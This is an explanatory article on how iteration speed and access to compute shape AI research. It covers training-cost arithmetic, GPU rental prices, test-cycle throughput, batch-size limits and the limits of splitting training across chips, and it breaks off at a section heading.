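# Iteration speed and access to compute in AI research

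## What an AI experiment is and what it costs

An experiment in AI research usually consists of training a model or running an existing one, then measuring how well it performs. Researchers judge most new ideas this way because they can rarely work out the answer on paper. Every experiment takes time and computing power. A team that waits a day for each result can try more ideas in a year than a team that waits a month, so iteration speed, or how quickly a team can test one idea and move on to the next, affects how fast the field can advance. Access to computing power affects which ideas get tested, because a company with many thousands of chips can run experiments that a university group cannot.

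Researchers call computing power for AI work "compute". They measure it in hours of chip time or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The chips are accelerators, which are suited to the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, and it is the usual unit for how much compute an experiment uses.

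### What researchers test

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network batches of examples and changes the parameters a little after each batch to reduce the loss, which measures the size of the network's errors. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token.

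Researchers can experiment with almost any choice in this process. The architecture is the layout of the formula, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. The optimiser is the rule that turns an error into a change in the parameters. The data mix sets the proportions of web pages, books, program code and other text. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. In that stage, researchers can vary the tasks, the scoring and the length of each attempt.

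To learn whether a change helps, a researcher needs a baseline, which is the same model without the change. An ablation changes or removes one component of a working system to measure how much that component contributed. The measure may be the loss on text the model has not seen, or the score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at slightly different scores, so a gain smaller than that variation is weak evidence that the change helped. Repeating the test with more seeds gives a firmer answer but multiplies the compute needed. A fair comparison also takes more compute, because a new method can look better merely because its settings were tuned more than the baseline's.

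Researchers usually have to run an experiment to learn its result, because theory can rarely predict it. No one can yet calculate from the description of a new architecture how well a large model built on it will perform after training. The components also interact, so a change may help with one optimiser and hurt with another. Explanations often come after the result or not at all. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several small changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Some of them lowered the loss, and developers have since adopted them widely, but he attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, had been in common use for about three years when Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*,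 found little support for its inventors' account of why it worked.

### From model size to hours of chip time

For an ordinary language model, two formulas give a fair estimate of what a training run takes. The first gives the arithmetic:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, another 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra operations needed to compare distant parts of a long text. For models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active ones.

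The second formula turns arithmetic into waiting:

Wall-clock time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Wall-clock time is the time between starting a run and getting its result. Peak speed is a chip's rated maximum speed. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed used for useful training arithmetic; chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text requires 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Such a model is small by current standards but large enough to be useful for trying out ideas. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so the run takes 300,000 seconds of chip time, or about 83 GPU-hours. That is three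 and a half days on one chip. On eight chips, a typical number for a single server, it is about ten hours if splitting the work adds no overhead, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the number of chips grows.

Forty per cent is a good utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. At those rates the example takes 96 to 225 GPU-hours. The paper assumes lower utilisation still for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the run generating its own attempts, which keeps the chips less busy.

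Size matters more than any of this. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs a hundred times the compute, or about 8,300 GPU-hours. That is 43 days on the same eight chips. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first and use scaling laws to estimate the results at full scale. These are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute.

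### How GPUs changed what researchers could try

The second formula divides by the chip's speed, so a faster chip can make experiments practical that would otherwise take too long. Until about 2009, most researchers trained neural networks on ordinary processors. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used graphics cards instead. For large deep belief networks, a type of model then in favour, their program ran up to 70 times faster than a version on a dual-core processor. The time needed to train a network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day, so a researcher could discover a mistake the next day rather than weeks later.

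Three years later Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the image classifier now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, or 240 to 288 GPU-hours on chips far slower than today's. A combination of such networks won that year's ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In an ablation, removing any one of the network's middle layers lowered the accuracy of its first guess by about two percentage points. According to the paper, the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long the team was willing to wait.

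### What a GPU-hour costs

Researchers without their own chips rent them. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $2.95 per GPU-hour for the H100 on 28 November 2026. At that price, the 83 GPU-hour run costs about $245. A careful comparison, with three seeds each for the baseline and the new method, takes six runs, or about 500 GPU-hours, and costs about $1,475. The same comparison on the model ten times larger would cost nearly $150,000, not counting runs that fail or need repeating.

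H100 rental prices fell for more than two years, then rose. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, shows its H100 index falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.81 in December 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The composite index hardly moved in the first three months of 2026, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer could get, because SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s, which customers rent without a long commitment, as sold out from February to April.

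Prices kept rising after that. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story, cites SemiAnalysis for a 60% increase in the one-year H100 price over twelve months. It also describes cloud providers that now insist on multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost up front, so a small team that can pay for only one experiment may find nobody willing to rent it chips for a few days. Prices rose faster for newer chips. Between January and the autumn, rates rose 35% for the H100, 160% for its successor, the H200, and 120% for the next-generation B200, according to figures from the data firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of the still newer B300 rose from $4.55 a year earlier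 to $7.72 at the end of October, then fell to $7.19 in November as new American export restrictions left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms.

These trackers agree much more on the direction of prices than on their level. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The 83 GPU-hour run would cost $228 at the transaction price and $293 at the advertised rate. The gap is wider for the B300, which EconoTimes put at $10.85 an hour in late November, about 50% more than the figure in The Business Times.

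### Experiments, final training runs and serving

A company that sells access to its models uses experiment compute to test ideas. Once it has settled on a recipe, it uses more compute for the final training run, which produces the model it releases, and then for running that model for users, which is called inference or serving. Company accounts seldom show experiment compute separately. The usual category, R&D compute, includes both experiments and final training runs.

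The most detailed estimate of a leading developer's compute spending is the one by Epoch AI, a research institute, for OpenAI in 2024. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, which brought total R&D compute, including training, to about $5 billion. It then separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for the released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give about 86 million GPU-hours, roughly a million times as many as the small run priced above.

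All the final runs cost roughly $500 million. Denain and Wu use the same estimate and put final runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The two-year assumption makes little difference, since counting only $1 billion of research compute would raise the share to about 12%. The investor documents are a bigger weakness, because they date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last quarter.

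Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. Final training runs took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, each over twelve months. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training total comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, none of the three companies comes close to spending most of its R&D compute budget on the models it releases. These percentages measure spending, and the split in FLOP may differ. Chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or after a job has failed, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

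Inference has since used a larger share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion in R&D compute spending for 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D and inference each used roughly half of the company's compute that year.

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the balance moved the other way, away from serving paying customers. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the 2026 total, down from at most 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's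 Hardware also subtracts an upper estimate for free use of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use. Customer demand exceeded what the company could supply throughout, so the low share spent on serving customers partly reflects a shortage of chips.

None of these figures isolates experiment compute. The nine tenths of OpenAI's R&D spending that did not go to final runs also paid for generating synthetic training data and for training models that were never released. Anthropic's two thirds includes the cost of running Claude for its own staff, some of whom use it for research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat experiment compute, training compute and the inference compute AI systems use to help with research as separate inputs to progress, because a shortage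 of any one could hold back the rest. They consider how laboratories divide their R&D spending among such inputs to be one of the biggest gaps in the public data, and ask the companies to publish the breakdown.

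## The test cycle and how many ideas a team can try

Training time is only part of the wait between having an idea and knowing whether it works. The full test cycle begins with design, when the researcher chooses a baseline, a model size and a metric for judging the result. The researcher then codes the change and debugs it on runs of a few minutes. On a shared cluster, the job may wait in a queue until enough chips are free. After the run, the researcher analyzes the results and decides what to test next.

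Analysis can take a while because a broken experiment often looks like a failed idea. Noam Shazeer, who wrote the paper on GLU variants, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that a bug in training code usually has no effect, but sometimes makes the model worse and sometimes better. A researcher who sees a slightly worse score can't tell at once whether the idea is bad or the code is wrong, and finding out may take another cycle.

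### What a faster run gains

A simple formula gives the number of tests a team can finish:

Tests per period = parallel slots × period ÷ cycle length

A slot is a set of chips large enough to run one test. Suppose a team has one slot and no queue. Each test needs 8 hours of human work (design, coding and analysis) and a 72-hour run, so a cycle takes 80 hours. In 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the team finishes 27 tests.

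| Change to the cycle | Human work (hours) | Run (hours) | Cycle (hours) | Tests in 2,160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 72 | 80 | 27 |
| Runs ten times faster | 8 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 142 |
| No human work | 0 | 72 | 72 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 300 |

Making runs ten times faster gives only 5.3 times as many tests, because each cycle still includes 8 hours of human work. If AI agents took over all the human design, coding and analysis but the runs took as long as before, the team could gain at most three tests.

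Both results are cases of Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, where the part of a program that cannot be split among them limits the gain from adding more. In its general form:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The run takes 90% of the 80-hour cycle, so making it ten times faster allows 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times as many tests. Even if the run took no time, the team could do only ten times as many tests.

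The best part of the cycle to shorten changes as runs get faster. With the original runs, halving the human work would add only one test to the 27. Once runs are ten times faster, human work takes up more than half of the cycle, and halving it would add about 50 tests to the 142. A second tenfold speedup in runs would add about 105, but that is only a 1.7-fold gain. Queues also reduce the total more when runs are short. A one-day wait for chips in each cycle would cut the total from 27 tests to 21 with the original runs, and from 142 to 55 with the tenfold faster ones.

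The example counts elapsed hours, which assumes that somebody is ready to start work whenever a run ends, day or night. A single researcher who works eight hours each weekday would complete fewer cycles. With 72-hour runs, that person could complete three cycles every two weeks, or about 19 in 90 days. With 7.2-hour runs, each test would finish overnight and the researcher could start a new one every weekday, for about 64 in all. The gain from faster runs therefore falls from 5.3 times to 3.3 times. Even faster runs would add nothing unless the human work also got shorter, because the result would already be ready by morning.

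More slots also raise the total, as long as people can keep them full. If every test needs its own 8 hours of work, one person working around the clock can keep at most ten slots full on the 80-hour cycle and fewer than two on the 15.2-hour cycle. Tests that share a design need less work each, because a researcher comparing ten settings of the same method can write the code once and start all ten runs from one script.

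### Tests in sequence and tests in parallel

The formula gives five tests for both one slot over five cycles and five slots over one cycle. But a researcher can learn much more from running the tests in sequence, because each result can guide the choice of the next test.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is a good example. A higher rate usually makes training faster, until training becomes unstable and the loss shoots up. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest stable rate and knows that it lies between 0.0001 and 0.1. The first test uses the geometric mean of those limits, about 0.003. If training is stable, the answer lies in the upper half of the range, and if not, in the lower half. Each further test halves the remaining range, so five tests in sequence narrow it to one of 2⁵, or 32, intervals and give the answer to within about 24%.

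Five tests run at once have to use rates chosen in advance. These divide the range into six intervals, each spanning about a factor of three. Matching the precision of the five sequential tests in a single round would take 31 parallel tests.

With an 80-hour cycle, however, the parallel tests finish in 80 hours, while the five sequential tests take 400. Researchers can also combine the two methods by running r rounds of k parallel tests, placing each round inside the interval that the last one picked out. This separates (k + 1)ʳ intervals. Two rounds of five tests separate 36 intervals in 160 hours. That is slightly more precise than five tests in sequence and takes less than half the time, but it uses twice the compute.

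The sequential method also depends more on every result being right. Near the edge of stability, whether a run fails can depend on the random seed. If the first result is misleading, all later tests fall in the wrong half of the range. When tests run in parallel, a single odd result often stands out from its neighbours.

Running tests in parallel loses little when the ideas are unrelated. If a team wants to try 20 unrelated changes to an architecture, the result of the first does little to help the team choose among the others. Its chance of success then depends mostly on how many ideas it can test. In the interview with Patel, one guest guessed that even an idea that a brilliant researcher feels certain about has a 2% chance of working. At that rate, a team has a 42% chance of at least one success if it tests 27 independent ideas, and a 94% chance if it tests 142.

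### From minutes to months

In talks around 2016, Jeff Dean, who helped build Google's machine-learning systems, grouped experiments by how long they take to produce results. When results arrive within minutes or hours, research is interactive, and researchers can try something else straight away. Dean considered one to four days tolerable, though researchers then have to run many experiments in parallel instead of working interactively. At one to four weeks, progress stalls and only high-value experiments are worth running. He advised against trying experiments that would take more than a month.

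The scale is a rule of thumb, but it fits the arithmetic of sequential tests. Someone who gets an answer every hour can find a learning rate by repeated halving in one working day. With three-day runs, the same search takes more than two weeks, so it makes sense to use extra compute to run tests in parallel. The ten-hour run of the 1-billion-parameter model described earlier is near the interactive end of the scale, while the 43-day run of the model ten times larger is in the range that Dean advised against. His limit applies to tests of ideas, and developers accept longer final training runs.

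Google Research, in *Computer Systems for Machine Learning*, calls fast turnaround a key way to accelerate machine learning research and gives it as a reason for building several generations of its own systems.

Dean and Shazeer still argued for short experiments years later. Shazeer told Patel that he dreamed of having an idea in the morning, coding it and getting first results within a day. He thought this was very achievable with a simple code base that researchers can easily copy and change. Dean agreed that it was possible at small scale, with experiments that take an hour or two instead of two weeks. He suggested testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, then scaling up only the promising ones. Shazeer complained that in practice everyone seems to want to run their experiment at maximum scale.

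After a good first result, researchers still have to test the idea on larger models and then combine it with other changes. According to Shazeer, changes that looked promising separately fail to work well together about half the time. The team then has to find out why, using larger, slower tests than the first one.

### How waiting affects people

The cycle formula counts an hour of waiting as an hour. The wait may set a researcher back by more than an hour, because they lose focus and forget details, or by less, if they have other useful work to do.

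In *Rapid Iteration in Machine Learning Research*, Carlini (2022) finds that his productivity begins to drop once a script takes longer than about a second to give useful output. He came from computer security, where he assumed something was wrong if a program took more than a second to start, and his new colleagues in machine learning laughed when he complained about waiting a minute.

His solution was a tool of about 100 lines that saves a program's state after its slow setup, such as loading a large dataset, so that he can change the rest of the code and rerun it from there. He first built it as a doctoral student to explore a collection of malware that took about a minute to load, and had used versions of it for about six years when he wrote his account. At 40 attempts a day, skipping a one-minute setup would save 40 minutes. The tool shortens the debugging before a three-day training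 run, but not the run itself.

Carlini's account is one person's experience. Researchers first measured how waiting affects programmers in the 1960s, when computer centres were deciding whether to let people work with a machine directly. Under the older batch system, a programmer handed in a job and collected the output later. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966; also reported in a journal in 1968) compared the two methods. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. They debugged one program online, with direct access to the computer, and the other offline, with a two-hour wait for every run.

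Debugging the algebra program took an average of 34.5 hours online and 50.2 hours offline. For the maze program, the averages were 4.0 and 12.3 hours. These figures include time spent waiting, so the trial's design caused part of the difference. Four two-hour waits would account for nearly all of the gap on the maze program.

The evidence is also thin. The difference became statistically significant only after Sackman and colleagues transformed the data and adjusted for each person's coding skill. Each group had only six people, so one slow programmer could change the average a lot. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, later pointed out that three of the twelve had worked in assembly language, a much more laborious way to program, and that two of those three took the longest of all. The spread of the algebra results implies that the slowest programmer, who needed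 170 hours, was in the offline group. Without them, the offline average falls to about 26 hours, which is less than the online average. The maze result is less sensitive to one person, since the offline average without the slowest programmer is still 9.6 hours, against 4.0 online.

A second trial by Sackman and colleagues suggests that interruptions can delay work by more than the length of the wait. Nine trainees solved one problem interactively and another under a rule that made them leave the system after every attempt. They typically waited only minutes for a free terminal, but the average debugging time on a sorting problem was 4.7 hours under this rule, compared with 0.71 hours interactively. On a harder puzzle, the averages were 13.6 and 9.2 hours. One possible reason is that people who can keep working do not have to recall the details of the problem each time. This trial was even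 smaller than the first, and again the difference in hours was not statistically significant.

Google has run a much larger experiment on shorter waits. Its developers regularly wait for a build, which turns source code into a program they can run. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023), by Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green of Google, examines how people respond to these delays. According to a summary by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, Google gave 15% of its developers faster build machines without telling them. For the median developer in this group, builds became only a few seconds shorter.

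Those developers soon reported slightly higher productivity, but their recorded behaviour did not change for two months. In the third month, they ran about one more build and submitted 24 more lines of code a week than the others. They also finished small and medium-sized changes in 14% less elapsed time. The effect lasted for two more months of the experiment. Jaspan and Green attributed the delay to people gradually adapting to the faster builds.

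They also found no threshold in the logs below which developers stay on task, though they had expected one. Any reduction in build time made developers more likely to keep working on the same task, although longer builds needed larger cuts to have an effect. In a separate survey, developers chose what to do during a build based on how long they expected it to take, and they often guessed wrong. DX concludes that a reliable estimate of the finishing time can help even when the build gets no faster.

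These findings apply best to the coding part of the test cycle, because someone debugging a training script has many short waits in a day, much like a developer waiting for builds. They apply less well to the training run. The longest fixed wait that Sackman and colleagues imposed was two hours, and a researcher with three days to wait will plan other work. The measures also differ from research output. A maze-solving program is either right or wrong, and a count of builds or lines of code doesn't show whether an idea was worth testing.

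### Whether slow tests produce better ideas

When a test takes ten minutes instead of a week, a researcher has less reason to think hard before starting one, and may be tempted to try things at random and keep whatever scores best, even when the gain is only noise. Sackman and colleagues report that critics of online computing raised a similar objection in the 1960s, expecting it to make programmers lazy and careless and their performance worse.

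The trials only partly supported the critics. The experienced programmers used more processor time online than offline, 1,266 seconds against 907 on the algebra program. Sackman and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying things out on the machine to save themselves effort. But the difference in processor time was not significant, and the trainees used far less of it when they worked interactively.

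Suppose that 2% of ideas are real improvements, that a test always detects them, and that seed variation makes 5% of useless ideas look like improvements. The team that runs 142 tests can expect about three real improvements and seven false ones. The team that runs 27 can expect about 0.5 real improvements and 1.3 false ones. False results outnumber real ones by about 2.5 to 1 for both teams, so testing faster produces more of each but doesn't change the proportion.

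The proportion does get worse if fast tests make researchers less selective. But thinking longer has to improve the choice of ideas a great deal to make up for the lost tests. To match the fast team's three real improvements, the slow team would need more than 10% of its ideas to work, over five times the fast team's rate. That may be possible in an area where good theory rules out most bad ideas in advance, but theory seldom does that in AI research.

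The fast team also has time to check its results. Repeating its ten apparent improvements with new seeds would take 152 hours, about 7% of the 90 days, and would remove most of the false ones. But if the team compares hundreds of variants on the same benchmark, some may win because they happen to suit those particular questions, and new seeds would not correct for that. The risk grows with the number of variants, so the team needs a second benchmark that it uses only for final checks.

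A team that runs fast tests can still have long-term aims. Bailis (2016), in *Lean Research*, argues that people who complain about a lack of long-term research often confuse the choice of a problem with the way researchers work on it. He advises pairing a broad hypothesis that may take years to test with a narrower one that researchers can settle in a few weeks or less. He worked in computer systems and doesn't report measurements to support this advice.

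In *Velocity in Research*, a set of Stanford University course slides, Bernstein makes a similar distinction. The researcher first has to identify the question that poses the biggest risk to the project, which takes thought, and then answer it as quickly as possible by leaving out everything else. One of his projects used an algorithm to learn how a team should organise itself, but nobody knew whether it would settle on an answer soon enough to be useful. Before building software for real teams, the researchers simulated teams with roughly accurate numbers and found that the algorithm probably would settle soon enough. Bernstein also warns that people who pursue a single approach can become too attached to it to judge it fairly. That is more likely when each test takes weeks and there is time to try only one approach.

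The objection is stronger for the largest experiments, which a team may be able to run only once. Shazeer told Patel that automating research would not speed these up. Researchers cannot repeat such a run to see whether the result was luck, so they gather very good people to work out why it succeeded or failed. Dean answered that more and better hardware would help.

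## How far more chips can shorten one experiment

A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments at once, but it usually cannot finish one experiment ten times faster. Training processes one batch of examples per step, and each step must wait for the previous one to update the parameters. The duration of a run is therefore the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Extra chips can make each step faster, or process larger batches so that the run needs fewer steps.

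### Splitting a run across chips

Training large models requires many chips for their memory alone. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that language models create, puts the memory needed for training at often 4 to 10 times the size of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which is already more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

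Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe the main ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and takes a share of the batch. Each copy uses its examples to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. The chips then average their gradients over the network, and every copy makes the same change. Twice as many chips can process twice as large a batch in the same time, but if the batch stays the same size, adding copies eventually leaves some with no examples to process.

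Tensor parallelism divides the tables of numbers inside each layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. This takes a lot of communication, so developers usually split layers only among chips in the same server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, and each group passes its results on to the next. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one group would be working at any moment and the run would be no faster. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first group can start on the second microbatch while the next group handles the first. With N groups and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

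Idle share = (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)

Eight groups are idle 88% of the time with one microbatch and 18% of the time with 32. More elaborate schedules can fill nearly all of this idle time by postponing calculations that no other group is waiting for.

Large runs combine these methods. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. The team tested its training speed on 32 to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens. With 4,096 GPUs, they got about 80% of the ideal speed-up, which would make training roughly 100 times as fast as with 32. The huge batch helped because it gave each GPU about 4,100 tokens even at the largest scale. A batch of that size suits a final training run on trillions of tokens, but a small test would waste most of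 it.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch reduces the number of steps because it gives a better estimate of the gradient. With a small batch, the estimate is noisy, so the program has to make small changes, many of which partly cancel out. Doubling a small batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic and hardly improves the step.

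McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how this trade-off behaves. For a model that has to reach a given level of performance, their result amounts to two formulas:

Steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

Examples = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

B is the batch size. S_min is the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with a very small batch. B_crit, the critical batch size, equals E_min ÷ S_min. Compute rises in proportion to the number of examples.

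| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Compute, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ × B_crit | 5 | 1.25 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from B_crit to four times B_crit cuts the steps by a factor of 1.6 but takes 2.5 times the compute. Increases below the critical size save more steps for less extra compute. Going from a quarter of B_crit to B_crit cuts the steps by a factor of 2.5 for 1.6 times the compute. If a laboratory already trains at B_crit and uses ten times as many chips to process ten times the batch, it finishes only 1.8 times sooner and uses 5.5 times as much compute. It can never quite double its speed this way, however many chips it adds.

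McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the limit ranged from tens of thousands of images per batch for an image classifier to millions of game moments for a system that played the video game Dota 2. For language models, the limit depends mainly on the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 1.6 million tokens, so the run takes about 12,600 steps. With ten times as much text, the batch could be only about three times as large, and the run would need 3.4 times as many steps.

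Below the limit, a larger batch barely changes the loss. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by no more than 0.004 in runs on 10.4 billion tokens, and cut the number of steps about eightfold.

### What newer measurements have corrected

McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a low-compute way to predict the critical batch size, based on how much the gradient varies between examples. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues found that this prediction was too low by several orders of magnitude for two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. To measure the critical batch size directly, they trained saved copies of a partly trained model for 2 billion more tokens each, using different batch sizes, and looked for the largest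 batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller ones.

The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at nearly 17 million tokens. A run can therefore begin with a small batch and double it as the limit rises. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. With enough chips to keep the time per step constant, the run would be about 1.75 times as fast for the same amount of arithmetic.

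The formulas may also fail under a schedule that many developers now use, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. In the formulas, a larger batch always needs more examples to reach the same loss. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found the reverse during the constant phase once the loss had fallen far enough. They replace B_crit with two quantities: the smallest batch that can reach the target loss at all, and the batch that reaches it with the fewest tokens. Both rise as the target gets lower. Their experiments covered models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters and used the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas McCandlish and colleagues assumed that researchers would adjust the learning rate to the batch. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

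The limit also depends on the optimiser. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that training with AdamW, a standard choice, became unstable as the batch grew. The newer Muon optimiser reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size, on a model with 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token.

When text is scarce and training repeats it many times, a large batch can make the result worse. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on repeated passes over the same 1 billion tokens. The best loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512, probably because the noise in small batches makes the text harder to memorise. With a short deadline, 64 GPUs and a large batch gave the best result, but when the deadline was four times as long, 16 GPUs and a small batch did better than that setup.

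### When communication sets the pace

Once the batch is as large as is useful, more chips can help only by making each step faster. Each chip then does less arithmetic per step but still has to exchange data with the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph distinguish two limits on this exchange. The first is bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can move per second. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, extra chips still speed up the run, but utilisation falls. In typical cases, ten times as many chips would make the run 4.6 to 5.6 times as fast.

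Latency is a stricter limit. Every multiplication and every message has a fixed delay, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for the smallest matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 and assumed 9 microseconds once they included the network. In their simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, all in sequence:

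Minimum time per step = 4 × layers × 9 microseconds

For 100 layers, that is 3.6 milliseconds. At that point, further chips add no speed at all.

Current runs are far above this floor, since one multiplication in a large model typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. For training runs of three months, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that data movement would start to reduce utilisation at about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time, and that latency would make runs above about 10³¹ FLOP impossible. These estimates depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows with scale. Under the most optimistic growth the two considered, the first threshold rises about 100,000-fold. Wider models with fewer layers would also lower the floor, but they found little research on how much that would reduce performance.

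In practice, delays slow training well before it reaches the theoretical floor. Coles and colleagues found that many small messages, each with its own fixed delay, slowed Apertus's training at large GPU counts even when the network had bandwidth to spare. Combining them into fewer, larger messages helped. Min simulated a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s and found that eight times as many chips cut the time per step from 2.10 to 0.56 seconds, a 3.75-fold speedup. Adding still more chips to split the model further didn't make steps any faster.

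Min also extrapolated to a model of that size trained on 214 passes over 10 trillion tokens. Training would take 340 million steps, or 22.6 years at 2.1 seconds each, on 6,144 GPUs. With eight times as many GPUs, or about 49,000, it would still take six years, given the 3.75-fold speed-up. These figures are only an illustration, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

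### Why reinforcement learning is slow on long tasks

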